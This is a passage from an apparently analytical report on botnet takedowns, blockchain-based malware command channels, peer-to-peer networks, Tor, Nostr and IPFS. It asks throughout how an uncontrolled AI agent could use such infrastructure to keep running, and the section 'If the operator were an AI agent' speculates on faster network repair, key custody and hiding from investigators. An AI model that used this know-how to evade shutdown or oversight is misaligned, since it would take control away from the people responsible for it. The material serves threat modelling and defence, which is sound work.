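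The defendants in the Glupteba botnet lawsuit offered Google a settlement in September 2022, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2022), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs. They would arrange for Google to receive the private keys for the botnet's Bitcoin addresses and would promise not to commit crimes, without admitting to having committed any. In return they wanted $1 million each, $110,000 for their lawyer, and a promise that Google would not report them to the police. They said they no longer had the keys but that their former employer, a Russian firm named Valtron, would supply them. Google called the offer extortionate and reported it to the police.

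Judge Denise Cote found that the defendants had set out to abuse the court system and profit from Google. She entered judgment against them and ordered them and their American lawyer to pay Google's legal fees. The lawyer said Cote had been "completely wrong" and asked her to reconsider.

The defendants believed the keys they offered would help Google shut the botnet down. That was technically plausible, since Google could have used them to publish the address of a sinkhole, but anyone who had kept a copy could have published a different address afterwards. Although no court could erase the message, a few people controlled it, and a court could name them even if it could not reach them in Russia. Cerber was the first malware known to have used Bitcoin in this way. According to *Watch Your Back* (2022), a study of criminal payments in Bitcoin, it used the ledger from July 2016 until late 2017,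 when police arrested the operators.

### When the people who run a ledger step in

A ledger's rules are whatever its node operators agree to enforce, so its community can collectively undo things that no individual user can. This has happened a few times, always in response to a large theft.

In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, the Ethereum investment fund, and drained about 3.6 million ether, then worth around $50 million. The fund's rules kept the attacker from withdrawing the money for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's users time to debate a response. On 20 July most of them adopted new software that moved the money to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. A minority thought no theft could justify rewriting the ledger and kept running the old version, which still exists as a separate currency called Ethereum Classic. The attacker kept a share of the money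 there.

BNB Smart Chain, where UNC5142 and several other groups kept their contracts, is easier to stop. In October 2022 a thief exploited a bridge between that ledger and a related one and created two million new BNB coins, worth more than $500 million. The project's staff asked the validators one by one to halt the chain. Only 26 were active, though they were spread across several time zones. The chain stopped for several hours and restarted with software that blocked the thief's accounts. The thief had already moved roughly $100 million to other ledgers.

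Sui, a newer ledger, went further in May 2025 after an attacker stole about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs on it. Sui's validators kept the chain running but ignored transactions from the attacker's addresses, which froze about $160 million. The attacker had already moved the other $60 million or so to Ethereum, where Sui's validators had no power. A week later, the holders of about 90% of the voting power approved a change that moved the frozen money, without the attacker's signature, to an account for repaying the victims. Critics said this showed that Sui was hardly decentralised.

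These episodes suggest that people can intervene in a public ledger. If validators refused transactions from a malware operator's wallet, as Sui's did with the thief's, the operator could no longer update the contract. The old message would remain readable, but defenders could then permanently take down the server it points to. A change like the one Ethereum made in 2016 could in principle replace the message as well.

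No ledger community took such a step against any of the malware campaigns described in the previous section, and they had less reason to. The three thefts hurt the ledger's own users and threatened the value of its currency. A contract that holds a web address for a password stealer doesn't harm those users, and the stealer's victims may never have heard of the ledger. Validators who removed one such contract would also face requests from governments and security companies to remove others. They would probably treat an uncontrolled agent the same way. An agent that stole hundreds of millions of dollars might provoke a freeze within hours, while one that stored a few pages of notes would be unlikely to attract their attention.

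*Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a speculative paper, predicts that control will instead move to the edges of the ledger. Websites could drop an agent from their listings, and issuers of stablecoins (tokens tied to the value of an ordinary currency) could freeze its holdings. The paper calls this "quarantine rather than culling". It is close to what Google asked of the access providers, and would run into the same difficulty when some companies cooperate and others don't.

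### The ledger as evidence

Botnet operators have often wiped a server by the time investigators reach it, but they cannot erase messages from a blockchain. Nozomi Networks used this permanent record to search Bitcoin's entire history for Glupteba's messages. Its researchers tried every decryption key they knew on the data attached to each transaction, then checked the results against more than 1,500 samples of the malware and against domain registration records. This gave them a dated list of the operators' actions over more than three years. For instance, the operators registered 17 domain names on 27 October 2022 and wrote nearly all of them to Bitcoin over the next two days. The operators also reused a single key in newer versions of the malware, so breaking the encryption once exposed every message protected with that key.

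Tracing payments can reveal addresses that appear in no known malware sample. *Watch Your Back* started from addresses known to belong to criminals and followed payments backwards and forwards. It also used programs that recognised the characteristic ways in which the groups behind Pony, Glupteba, Cerber and Skidmap sent messages, and these programs found addresses that nobody had previously connected with the malware. After Pony's operators redesigned their channel following the takeover, Taniguchi and Doerr could no longer interfere with it, but they could still watch every change the operators made.

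Tracing payments to a person usually means finding a company that knows its customers' identities. Nozomi Networks believes that Glupteba's addresses received funds from at least five merchants and exchanges. VMRay, a malware-analysis company, worked with the tracing company Iknaio to follow payments related to a program stored on BNB Smart Chain. They traced the payments across several ledgers and found leads that VMRay thought could help police identify the culprits. Cong, Harvey and colleagues (2022) cite this kind of transparency in *An Anatomy of Crypto-Enabled Cybercrimes* to argue that broad restrictions on cryptocurrency may not work, and that tracing payments is an effective way to track and shut down the dominant criminal groups.

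It is somewhat optimistic to expect a payment trail to stop ledger malware. Google knew the names of two alleged Glupteba operators and won its case, but the botnet was spreading again within weeks. UNC5342's hackers work for the North Korean government, which is unlikely to arrest them. A payment trail helps most when it leads to someone in a country whose police will act on it. For an uncontrolled agent, the trail might lead to the person who first funded it, or to nobody. Encryption could hide what such an agent wrote on a ledger, but anyone could see when it wrote, how often, and from which wallet.

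The ledger also contains much more information about operators than about victims. With a conventional botnet, Raghuprasad notes, researchers can use the traffic that reaches a sinkhole to map the infections and warn the affected organisations. A ledger does not record lookups, so the only outsiders who can map infections by ledger malware this way are the access providers that answer those lookups.

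## Peer-to-peer botnets and the operations against them

Dysphoria's machines look up their first contacts on a blockchain, but some older botnets used no outside directory. The machines in these older botnets store one another's addresses and relay commands to one another, so defenders have no command server to seize and no access provider to ask for help. Police and researchers have worked against these networks for almost twenty years, and their results suggest how much protection such a network could offer an uncontrolled agent.

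### How the machines find and obey one another

Each infected machine keeps a peer list, which holds the internet addresses of some other infected machines. At regular intervals it contacts a few of them, asks for new commands and trades addresses, so the list stays current as computers go offline. The operator gives a new command to a handful of machines and waits for it to spread. *SoK*, a 2013 study by Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues, compared twelve versions of such malware and found that the interval between contacts ranged from 30 seconds to 40 minutes.

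Anyone can get onto a peer list, because checking every member's identity would take a central authority, which these networks try to avoid. Researchers can therefore write a program that imitates an infected machine, join the network and hand out false addresses. A machine with only the defenders' addresses on its list is cut off from its operator and reports to a sinkhole instead. Defenders can also break the links without replacing them, which splits the network into fragments. Rossow and colleagues prefer sinkholing because it leaves a log of infected machines whose owners somebody can warn, while a fragmented network is almost impossible for anyone to reach again.

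Home routers and firewalls make this harder. They let an infected computer connect to others but block connections it didn't start, and most of the machines in the botnets that Rossow and colleagues measured were behind one. Defenders can give such a machine false addresses only when it requests addresses.

A newly infected machine also needs a first contact, a step called bootstrapping. The malware usually carries a starter list of addresses, and researchers who capture a copy can use the same list to join the network. Because these addresses go out of date, some designers add a fallback. If the peer-to-peer version of Zeus, which stole banking passwords, went seven days without an update, it tried a set of fixed addresses and then domain names from a list of 1,000 that it generated each week. A fallback like this can restore a botnet after a sinkholing, but it makes the operator depend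 on domain registrars again.

Since strangers can join, the machines need a way to recognise their operator, and most of these botnets use digital signatures. The operator signs each command with a private key, and every copy of the malware contains a matching public key that can check a signature but not produce one. All the peer-to-peer botnets active in late 2012 did this, and Rossow and colleagues considered it real security, unlike the botnets' encryption, whose keys researchers could always extract from the malware. Some designs still let an outsider resend an old command that the operator had signed. A bigger weakness is that anyone who obtains the private key can control the botnet. Signatures also don't guarantee delivery, so a sinkhole can block a validly signed command by not passing it on.

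### Storm, Waledac and Kelihos

Storm began to spread by email at the end of December 2006, often disguised as a greeting card. Holz, Steiner and colleagues (2008), in *Measurements and Mitigation of Peer-to-Peer-based Botnets*, found that for a time it sent more than 10% of the spam reaching their test addresses. Its first version ran on Overnet, a file-sharing network that still had ordinary users. Members of Overnet could publish information under a label and search for labels that others had used. Each day, Storm's machines calculated 32 labels from the date and searched for them. The operator could make the same calculation and left commands under those labels. Holz and colleagues collected the labels by running the malware repeatedly in a controlled environment, and could get future ones by setting the computer's clock forward.

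Storm did not sign its commands. Anyone on the network could publish under the day's labels, so the researchers could crowd out the operator's entries with their own. The method, which the security news site Dark Reading called "polluting" the botnet, largely disabled communication in the researchers' test. In October 2007 the operators moved newer versions of Storm to a private, lightly encrypted network, but the flaw remained. The move also made infected machines easier to count, since the private network had no uninfected members. *MoZombie*, a 2026 study of a later botnet by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, reports that the resulting estimates ranged from 6,000 to 80,000 machines online at once. Other researchers showed in 2008 that an outsider could make Storm's machines run any program.

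These were demonstrations, and Storm's operator soon had a new spam botnet, Waledac, which appeared in December 2008. Microsoft took Waledac's domain names in 2010, and Kelihos followed late that year. Kelihos signed its commands with a strong key, so outsiders could not issue their own, but its peer lists were much less secure. Infected machines prioritized recently active addresses, and outsiders could replace a machine's entire list at once, so false addresses spread through the network with little further effort.

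Defenders used this to sinkhole the first version of Kelihos in September 2011, when it had about 40,000 machines, and the second in March 2012, when it had more than 100,000. A third version was running before the end of that month, using almost the same protocol. The operators apparently found it easier to infect new machines than to fix the peer lists. Rossow and colleagues expected another sinkholing to succeed, but warned that Kelihos needed constant tracking because its operators kept changing the encryption and details of the protocol.

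Kelihos ended for good in April 2017, when police in Spain arrested Pyotr Levashov and defenders again redirected the infected machines to a sinkhole. CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet* identifies Levashov as the main figure behind Kelihos, Waledac and Storm. If that is right, one man kept a spam botnet going for ten years despite at least three takedowns. He lost his machines each time, but he kept his customers and still knew how to infect more computers.

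### ZeroAccess and GameOver Zeus

In November 2012 Rossow and colleagues examined every peer-to-peer botnet they knew to be active, eleven networks from four malware families. They tested their attack methods on a small scale against the live networks and counted the infected machines in two ways. A crawler asked machines for their peer lists, while a sensor joined the network and waited for others to contact it. In the larger of the two networks running the Sality malware, the crawler found 22,351 internet addresses in a day and the sensor found 912,090. Crawling can therefore greatly underestimate a botnet's size, although in the newer networks of the ZeroAccess family the sensors found less than twice as many addresses as the crawler. Sensors can overcount, because a computer may change its address during the day. The 193,495 addresses that the Zeus sensor recorded belonged to about 140,000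 machines.

Every network had at least one exploitable weakness, but Rossow and colleagues judged Kelihos and ZeroAccess relatively easy to sinkhole and found Zeus and Sality highly resistant. This resistance did not predict how long a botnet lasted. ZeroAccess was one of the longest-lived families in the study despite its weak design, so some botnets probably lasted because nobody had made a serious effort against them.

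ZeroAccess installed other programs on victims' computers and made money from fraudulent clicks on advertisements. By 2013 it included about 1.9 million machines. Its second version accepted unsolicited peer lists, which Rossow and colleagues said made poisoning "almost trivial". In July 2013 the security company Symantec used this weakness to cut off more than half a million machines, about a quarter of the total. The operators had begun sending out a corrected version a few weeks earlier, which protected the machines that already had it. The paper by Rossow and colleagues, published in May, may have prompted the correction, although it left out details that would help criminals.

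That December, Microsoft, the FBI and Europol targeted the servers that ran the advertising fraud instead of the peer-to-peer network. The operators sent new instructions through the network within a day, but after police followed up, they issued an update containing the words "WHITE FLAG" and stopped. ZeroAccess resumed in March 2014 and again in January 2015, by which time only about 55,000 addresses were active and the operators had apparently stopped recruiting machines. Rossow and colleagues had suggested attacking a botnet's income when its network was too strong to disrupt. The method worked fairly well against ZeroAccess, whose network was weak.

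The peer-to-peer version of Zeus is better known as GameOver Zeus. It blocked any address that contacted its machines too often, which slowed attempts to alter many peer lists. It also had fallback domain names that changed weekly, so Rossow and colleagues expected a sinkholing to work only briefly unless several domain registries cooperated. Police and companies from about a dozen countries arranged that cooperation in Operation Tovar, which the US government announced in June 2014. They manipulated the peer lists, seized servers and used a court order to keep the operators from getting the fallback domains.

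The FBI estimated that between 500,000 and a million computers were infected. Mohammed and colleagues cite a peak of about 200,000, which probably reflects machines counted on the network rather than all infections. About six weeks after the operation, the US Department of Justice reported that nearly all the active machines were contacting the government's substitute server and that infections had fallen by 31%. The operation had almost completely ended the criminals' control, but more than two thirds of the computers were still infected.

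US prosecutors charged Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian, with running GameOver Zeus but could not arrest him. A new version of the malware without the peer-to-peer network appeared in July 2014 but never approached the size of the original.

### Sality, the network that lasted until 2026

Sality started in 2003 as a virus that attached itself to program files, and its peer-to-peer version dates from early 2008. Rossow and colleagues considered it extremely resistant to sinkholing because its machines rated one another. Peers gained reputation by answering correctly, and a newcomer could take a place on a machine's peer list only from a peer with a poor reputation. The researchers' sinkholes earned good ratings by following the protocol exactly, but they struggled to displace genuine peers that also had good ratings. The researchers did find a flaw they could use against machines that outsiders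 could contact directly.

On 31 August 2026 the security company CrowdStrike cut the Sality botnet off from its operator. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) describes how the operation used the machines' regular checks on one another to attack their peer lists. It started with the "super peers", the publicly reachable machines that carried the network's traffic. Machines behind routers lost their genuine contacts later, when they checked in with a sinkhole. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* adds that American authorities seized domains linked to the botnet, while Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against others in Europe. These domains hosted files that Sality's machines were instructed to download.

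Tillmann Werner, a CrowdStrike researcher who co-authored the 2013 study, called the Sality operation the company's most complex botnet takeover, according to The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*. The operator's own design helped the takeover. Sality spread by modifying files on victims' disks, so an improved version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files. CrowdStrike concludes that the operator could not fix any of the protocol's weaknesses. Sality signed the files it distributed, but its machines accepted any reachable machine that answered correctly as a peer.

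Europol put Sality's peak at "up to one million" machines, according to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026), and at over one million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *International Operation Disrupts Sality P2P Botnet*. The 2013 study's sensors also recorded about a million addresses in a day. Just over 15,000 machines were left by the time of the takedown. A count of addresses is not a count of machines, but Sality had clearly lost most of its size before CrowdStrike intervened, perhaps because people had replaced their old Windows computers. CrowdStrike rightly presents the operation as proof that peer-to-peer networks are not invincible, but it came eighteen years after Sality adopted the design, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that Europol had supported efforts against the botnet since 2017.

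Sality was also cheap to run. For its last eight years it mainly distributed a program that replaced cryptocurrency addresses on a victim's clipboard with the criminal's own. CrowdStrike estimates this brought in at least $150,000, which was enough for one person with few expenses running a network that needed little attention. That program and any others Sality installed will remain on the infected computers until somebody removes them. The Record reported no arrests and said it was unclear whether the operator would try to rebuild.

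Some newer botnets use more than one kind of channel. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* describes a botnet with four, including the Solana ledger and BitTorrent's peer-to-peer network. Defenders had to deal with all four together.

### Mozi after its shutdown

Mozi appeared in September 2019 and infected routers, cameras and video recorders through weak passwords and old software flaws. Infected devices found one another through BitTorrent's network and shared settings files containing the operator's orders. Each device also stored a copy of the malware and served it to new victims. Mozi infected more than 1.5 million devices in total, and The Record reports that China arrested its creators in 2021.

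Mozi kept running after the arrests, but its activity collapsed in August 2023, first in India on 8 August and then in China on 16 August. The security company ESET found the cause the next month. Its *Who killed Mozi?* describes a settings file that told each device to download an update. The update stopped the original malware, replaced it, switched off some services and closed some of the ports that attackers could use. The sender had signed the settings file with the correct private key. ESET suggested that the sender might be Mozi's creators or Chinese police who had forced them to cooperate. Rossow and colleagues had raised the second possibility in general terms ten years earlier, when they suggested that police who captured an operator's equipment might order the infected machines to clean themselves.

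Mozi is still spreading. Mohammed and colleagues monitored it for ten months in 2025 and saw an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day. Earlier studies had found about 17,000 a day in 2022 and between 10,000 and 20,000 in 2019. The studies used different instruments, but if their counts are roughly comparable, infections have fallen by only about a quarter since 2022, much less than the sudden collapse suggested.

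Half of the infections last under about ten and a half hours, and the botnet survives because its machines keep infecting new ones. At one internet provider in Pakistan, the number of infected addresses rose from 4 to 1,014 after early September 2025, which Mohammed and colleagues think may be due to old devices coming online. A small group of long-lasting machines also keeps the network connected. Only 83 machines stayed active the whole time the researchers were collecting peer lists, but 71% of the others had listed at least one of them.

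Nobody seems to control Mozi now. The researchers saw no new settings files or versions of the malware, and the two most common settings files still direct machines to report to a website that appears to be offline. The newest software flaw that Mozi exploits has a catalogue number from 2022, so someone probably continued to develop it after the arrests. Mohammed and colleagues warn that its creators could revive it. They would need the private key to do so, and anyone else with the key could also revive it.

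### What stopped these botnets

| Botnet | Size | What defenders struck | Measured effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | 6,000 to 80,000 machines online at once | The places where machines looked for commands, in a test | Communication largely stopped during the test | Waledac and Kelihos succeeded it |
| Kelihos | About 40,000 machines in 2011; over 100,000 in 2012 | Peer lists, then the operator in 2017 | The first two versions stopped working | New versions followed until the arrest |
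| ZeroAccess | About 1.9 million machines in 2013 | Peer lists, then advertising-fraud servers | Over 500,000 machines lost contact in July 2013 | It resumed in 2014 and 2015, much smaller |
| GameOver Zeus | 500,000 to 1 million computers | Peer lists, servers and fallback domains | Nearly all active machines lost contact; infections fell 31% in six weeks | A smaller successor dropped the peer-to-peer design |
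| Mozi | Over 1.5 million devices in total | The malware itself, through a signed command | Activity collapsed in August 2023 | About 12,500 hosts a day in 2025, with no visible operator |
| Sality | About 1 million machines at its peak; over 15,000 in 2026 | Peer lists and download sites | CrowdStrike says all machines now contact its sinkholes | The operator is still free |

The peer-to-peer design delayed defenders, who had to work out each botnet's protocol before they could begin and, for GameOver Zeus and Sality, needed partners in several countries. The delay varied widely. The first version of Kelihos lasted less than a year, while Sality's network lasted eighteen years. The difference depended partly on how well the programmers did their work and partly on how much anyone wanted to shut the botnet down.

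Altering peer lists usually worked, but it left the malware on the machines and the operator free to infect others. A lasting result usually also required arresting the operator, as with Kelihos, using the operator's key, as with Mozi, or cleaning the infected machines. None of these measures guaranteed that a botnet would disappear. Mozi survived the arrest of its creators and then, in a reduced form, a shutdown order signed with their key, but GameOver Zeus never recovered even though its alleged operator stayed free. Six cases are too few to show which measure matters most, especially since defenders often took several at once. The Glupteba botnet fits the general pattern, because its operators rebuilt it after losing their servers.

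Removing the malware from infected machines is the most reliable remedy in principle, but it is slow because it depends on many different owners to act. Defenders could sometimes remove it themselves by exploiting flaws in the malware, but Rossow and colleagues noted in 2013 that their field considered this unethical because a mistake could damage a stranger's computer.

### If the operator were an AI agent

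Levashov's arrest worked because he had kept rebuilding the botnet and could no longer do so. Police can't arrest an AI agent, but they could arrest people who launched or helped it, and a company could cut off an agent that depended on its model. If an agent had its own weights and several working copies, there would be no single person or copy whose removal would stop the rebuilding.

An agent might also repair its network faster than criminals do. The malware on Sality's machines behaved in 2026 much as it had in 2008, and Mozi's devices still report to a dead website, but ZeroAccess's operators saved most of their network by correcting it just before Symantec acted. An agent that watched its own connections might notice that peers were disappearing and send out a correction within hours. Nobody has reported an agent running a botnet this way, so that speed is a guess. A machine that had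 already lost all its genuine peers couldn't receive the correction.

An agent would find the signing key harder to protect than a human operator would. A human can keep it on a computer outside the botnet or on an unplugged memory stick, but an agent has to keep it where its running copies can use it. If every copy holds the key, investigators who seize any one copy may be able to command the whole network, as somebody did with Mozi. If only one copy holds it, the network again depends on a single machine.

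Cleaning infected machines would work as well against a botnet run by an AI agent as against one run by a human. But it might not stop the agent itself, because the cameras and routers in a botnet like Mozi are far too weak to run a large language model. The agent would be running on other computers, which defenders would have to find separately.

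## Message relays, anonymity networks and distributed file storage

Sality and Mozi ran on computers that criminals had infected. Other decentralised networks run on computers whose owners volunteer or are paid to take part, and many of their users have nothing to do with crime. Nostr passes messages through relays, Tor conceals who is communicating with whom, and IPFS and Arweave store files. Usually nobody has promised to keep what is on such a network, although people often assume it is permanent because no single company controls it. The owner of each computer decides what to store, and a message or file disappears when the last owner with a copy deletes it.

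### Nostr relays

Nostr is a set of rules for exchanging messages, best known as the basis of a social network resembling Twitter. Users sign their messages and send copies to several relays. According to the project's website, *Notes and Other Stuff Transmitted by Relays*, a relay can't alter a message without invalidating the signature, but the relay's operator can decide "what to store and for how long". The site labels this policy "Pro-censorship". Nobody owns the rules, but each relay has an owner who may reject any message. In the site's demonstration, a program sends a test message to three relays, and one refuses it because the sender isn't a paying member.

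Nostr therefore has no general retention period. One relay might keep a message for years while another drops it within days. Nobody, including the message's author, can make every relay delete it. *Navigating Decentralized Online Social Networks*, a 2025 overview, cites measurements showing that the availability of relays can be a problem, partly because of what they cost to run. Some relays now charge small fees, mainly to keep out fake accounts. Anyone can start a relay, but it also needs a server that someone owns and pays to host.

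To find a message, a reader needs to know who wrote it and which relays have it. Nostr users publish a list of the relays they write to, and their followers' software checks the list for changes. A user banned by a relay can publish a new list, which works well as long as followers can find it. *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (2024) points out that two people can reply to each other only if they have at least one relay in common, so it is hard to predict who will see a message. The paper describes a rival network and might be expected to stress this, but it also quotes Nostr's creator, who wrote that "there are no guarantees of anything".

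*NostrAgent* (2026), a design for giving AI agents identities on Nostr, accepts the same weakness in exchange for resistance to censorship. Nostr's relays never synchronise, so two readers who consult different relays can see different sets of messages. If an agent trying to coordinate with another finds no reply, it can't tell whether the other agent didn't answer or the relay didn't keep the answer.

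Some AI agents already use Nostr openly. Soapbox's *Clawstr* presents the company's service of the same name as an alternative to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and reports that agents are posting, voting and forming communities there, though Soapbox is describing its own product. Soapbox also argues that Nostr removes the danger of a platform deleting a user's content, which is true of the network as a whole but not of any one relay. Posting to Nostr doesn't make an agent uncontrolled, since whoever runs the agent can still switch it off. There is no well-known case of malware taking orders through Nostr relays, or of an uncontrolled agent keeping notes on them, although a small case could easily have gone unreported.

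### Files on IPFS and Arweave

IPFS, the InterPlanetary File System, lets people fetch a file from any computer that has a copy. A file's IPFS address is a code calculated from its contents, whereas an ordinary web address names a place, such as a particular server. The reader can therefore check that the file is genuine no matter who supplied it. As Lukac explains in a tutorial for programmers, two identical files have the same address, and a computer that receives both stores only one. Changing a single letter produces a different address. Anyone who has only the old address will keep getting the old version, or nothing if no copies remain.

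An IPFS address does not guarantee that the file is still stored. A computer on the network usually keeps a file for a while after somebody requests it, then deletes it to free up space unless the computer's owner has "pinned" it (marked it to be kept). Pinata, a company that pins files for customers, writes that storage on IPFS is "as permanent as you want it to be". If a customer unpins a file, Pinata's computers remove it, and nobody can reach it unless another computer has a copy. Pinata presents this as an advantage over blockchains, since companies must sometimes delete data by law. Its account is credible because a seller of storage has more reason to exaggerate how long files last than to understate it.

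The pinning company can also change its terms. Infura, a large provider of blockchain services, now offers its IPFS service only to customers whose access keys were active in late 2024, according to MetaMask's *How to pin IPFS files on Infura*. Someone who relies on one such company is in much the same position as the customer of an ordinary web host. Chainscore Labs' *Why IPFS Alone is Not Enough for Permanent Data Storage* says that even Bored Ape Yacht Club, a collection of digital pictures that sold for very high prices, had broken links because of how it stored its images. The ledger held the owners' tokens but not the pictures.

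Arweave tries to keep files available for decades by paying computer owners to store them. The user pays once, when storing a file, and part of the payment goes into a fund that pays these owners over time to keep the network's files, which Chainscore Labs calls an "endowment model". The user can't remove the file later. To read it, someone needs its identifier and access to a working computer on the network that has a copy. Most people use a gateway, a website that fetches files from the network and shows them in a normal browser.

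Arweave's promise depends on its fund, which will last only if storage keeps getting cheaper and enough people still find it worthwhile to take part. Each participant can decline to store a particular file, and a gateway can refuse to show it, but neither can delete the copies that others hold. The network has been running only since 2018, so it is too early to know whether a plan made for many decades will work.

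### InterPlanetary Storm and NKAbuse

Criminals have used IPFS to host phishing pages, which imitate familiar login forms to collect passwords. Victims usually reach these pages through a gateway, whose operator can block the address. The same page may still open through another gateway as long as any computer has the file. Phishing pages need to last only until enough people have entered their passwords, so they make little use of permanent storage.

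The best-documented criminal case involving IPFS is a botnet. The Record's *FBI takes down IPStorm malware botnet as hacker behind it pleads guilty* describes InterPlanetary Storm, which researchers first saw in June 2019. It began on Windows computers and later spread to Linux, Mac and Android devices. It stood out because it used IPFS's peer-to-peer protocol to communicate with infected machines and relay commands to them. (The same article mentions a warning from Cisco in 2022 that hackers were exploiting IPFS widely.)

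The operator, Sergei Makinin, made money by renting out his victims' internet connections. Customers who wanted to hide the source of their traffic could pay hundreds of dollars a month to send it through thousands of infected computers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian and Moldovan National Pleads Guilty to Operating Illegal Botnet Proxy Service* records that he advertised more than 23,000 of these connections on a public website and admitted gaining at least $550,000. He pleaded guilty in September 2023 to three counts of damaging computers and agreed to give up the cryptocurrency wallets linked to the scheme. Two months later, the FBI announced that it had dismantled the botnet.

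The Department of Justice doesn't explain how investigators found Makinin, but he had websites, customers and payments, which a peer-to-peer protocol couldn't conceal. The FBI worked with police in Spain and the Dominican Republic and had help from three security companies. They disabled the systems Makinin had set up but left the malware on victims' devices. The Record notes that the FBI has removed malware from victims' devices in several other cases, and that the practice remains controversial. The authorities didn't have to shut down IPFS or ask its other users to do anything.

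Kaspersky (2023) investigated an attack that December and found malware that communicated through NKN, a peer-to-peer network that uses blockchain technology. The malware, which Kaspersky named NKAbuse, could flood a target with traffic or give an outsider control of the infected computer, and Kaspersky identified possible victims in Colombia, Mexico and Vietnam. NKAbuse only slightly resembles EtherHiding, despite the words "Blockchain Technology" in Kaspersky's headline, because it used its network to exchange messages, while EtherHiding leaves text on a ledger for machines to find later. It is less clear what became of NKAbuse than of InterPlanetary Storm.

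### Tor and the Mevade botnet

Tor protects its users by sending their traffic through three volunteer-run computers in turn, with a layer of encryption for each, so that no single computer has access to both the traffic's source and its destination. Tor also calls these computers relays, but unlike Nostr's relays, they don't store messages for later.

A website can also use Tor to hide its location. *Protecting Tor from botnet abuse in the long term* (Hopper, 2013) explains how these "hidden services" worked at the time. The service created a key and derived its address from it. It then arranged for at least three relays to accept requests on its behalf and published a signed notice listing them, which other relays stored. A visitor looked up the notice, chose another relay as a meeting point, and sent its details to the service through one of the listed relays. The visitor and the service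 each built a path to the meeting point, which kept their internet addresses hidden from each other.

The contents of a Tor onion service stay on its own server. Tor keeps no copy, so the site disappears if the server's owner or hosting company switches the server off. Visitors need the address, the Tor software and an internet connection that doesn't block Tor. The main protection is that people who want the server removed have trouble locating it. That could help an uncontrolled agent on a rented machine stay hidden from investigators, but it wouldn't protect the agent if the company that owns the machine noticed what its customer was running.

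In August 2013 the operators of a large botnet tried Tor as a command channel. The malware, known as Mevade or Sefnit, dated from 2009 and made money mainly from fraudulent clicks on advertisements. Its infected machines started contacting a hidden service, and the number of daily Tor clients rose from under one million to nearly six million in three weeks. The infected machines sent very little data, but every new path through Tor requires its relays to do heavy calculation, and each contact with a hidden service required several paths. Many relays ran out of processing power. When a path failed, the software tried again, which added to the load. Hopper reports that the time to download a small file doubled from 1.5 to 3 seconds.

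Tor Project's *How to handle millions of new Tor clients*, published on 5 September 2013, argued that growth that fast couldn't come from individual people deciding to install the program. It therefore rejected some people's early hope that the new users were activists in Syria or Russia. The Tor Project, which develops the software, first considered refusing connections from outdated versions, but the botnet was running the recommended version. The project then released an update that made relays give priority to a newer type of request, which needed less computation. The infected machines couldn't send these requests, so ordinary users who updated were served before the botnet. By late September the download time was down to about two seconds.

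Hopper also considered blocking the botnet's hidden service, which would have been easy to recognise because it attracted about ten times as many lookups as all other hidden services together. But he noted that Tor's software retried failed lookups, so a block could increase the load, and that the operators could spread their traffic over many addresses. He also worried about retaliation, because a botnet of that size could have brought down the whole network, and that once Tor had a way to block one hidden service, somebody could use it for censorship.

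Hopper preferred limiting how many paths any one user could build, with a higher limit for busy services that went through an extra step. In a simulation with 20 relays, 200 ordinary users and 500 infected machines, this brought performance back to roughly what it was without the botnet. The simulation was much smaller than Tor, and Hopper acknowledged that botnet operators could try to get around the limit, for example by having the command server join Tor as a relay so that its requests would look like other people's.

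Most of the improvement came from cleaning infected computers. More than four million had the malware, according to Help Net Security's *Sefnit Trojan endangers users even after removal*. Microsoft's security programs first removed the malware but left the copy of Tor it had installed. That copy couldn't update itself, so a future flaw in it might have let other criminals into those computers. Microsoft then removed it from about two million machines in two months. The headline of CoinDesk's *Microsoft Destroys Bitcoin Mining Botnet Sefnit* (2014) overstates the result, since around two million machines still had that copy of Tor. Microsoft targeted the service that the malware had started, although some later accounts say it deleted Tor from people's computers.

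Moving to Tor was a bad decision for Mevade's operators. They had kept a low profile for years, and Trend Micro's *On the Actors Behind MEVADE/SEFNIT* argues that the sudden load on Tor exposed both the malware and the people responsible. This is only partly right. The surge did lead others to investigate, but Trend Micro had been investigating since early 2013 and already knew who some of the people were. It connected the malware to an Israeli advertising-software company with contractors in Ukraine, partly because it found infections in 68 countries and virtually none in Israel. The Tor Project thought it "silly" to hide millions of machines behind about 4,000 relays when the botnet could have hidden its own traffic.

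Smaller operations attract less attention. Microsoft (2026) describes malware that has been spreading since February 2026, partly on USB sticks, and uses its own copy of Tor to contact a hidden service. It monitors the clipboard for the keys to cryptocurrency wallets and replaces copied payment addresses with the criminals' own. Because Tor conceals the server's location, Microsoft advises defenders to look for suspicious behaviour on the infected computer. A few copies of an AI agent would likewise put no noticeable strain on Tor, so Mevade's exposure reflects the size of that botnet more than how well Tor would hide a small group of agents.

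### The cost of blocking these networks

Journalists and activists use Tor because somebody may punish them for what they read or write. The same protection hinders investigators, and Tor can't offer it only to people with good intentions. Lukac gives a simpler example, in which someone whose government has banned Wikipedia can still read a copy on IPFS. *The Activist's Guide to the Decentralized Social Universe* (2026) examines how decentralised social networks can support collective action. Its sources include a study of Jordan's decision to block Grindr, a dating app used mainly by gay men, which shows how quickly people can lose an ordinary service when their government disapproves of them.

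Some governments block Tor. In the discussion below its 2013 post, the Tor Project explained that China showed no surge from the Mevade botnet because Tor couldn't connect from there without software to get around the block. The same was true of Iran. The blocks kept the botnet off Tor in both countries, but they also kept out people who needed Tor and didn't know how to get that software. An office that blocks Tor on its own computers does much less harm, since its staff can usually use another connection.

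The abuse also harms lawful users. Mevade slowed Tor for all of them, and a reputation for hosting malware gives governments and companies an excuse to block a network altogether. Lawful users therefore have good reason to want criminals removed, provided the method is narrow enough. The remedies in the two largest cases here were narrow. Microsoft cleaned computers that Mevade had infected, and the FBI went after the man who ran InterPlanetary Storm. The closest equivalent for an uncontrolled agent would be to find the computers it runs on and ask their owners to stop it, which would leave everyone else's messages and files alone.

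## What an AI agent needs to keep running, and what a ledger can supply

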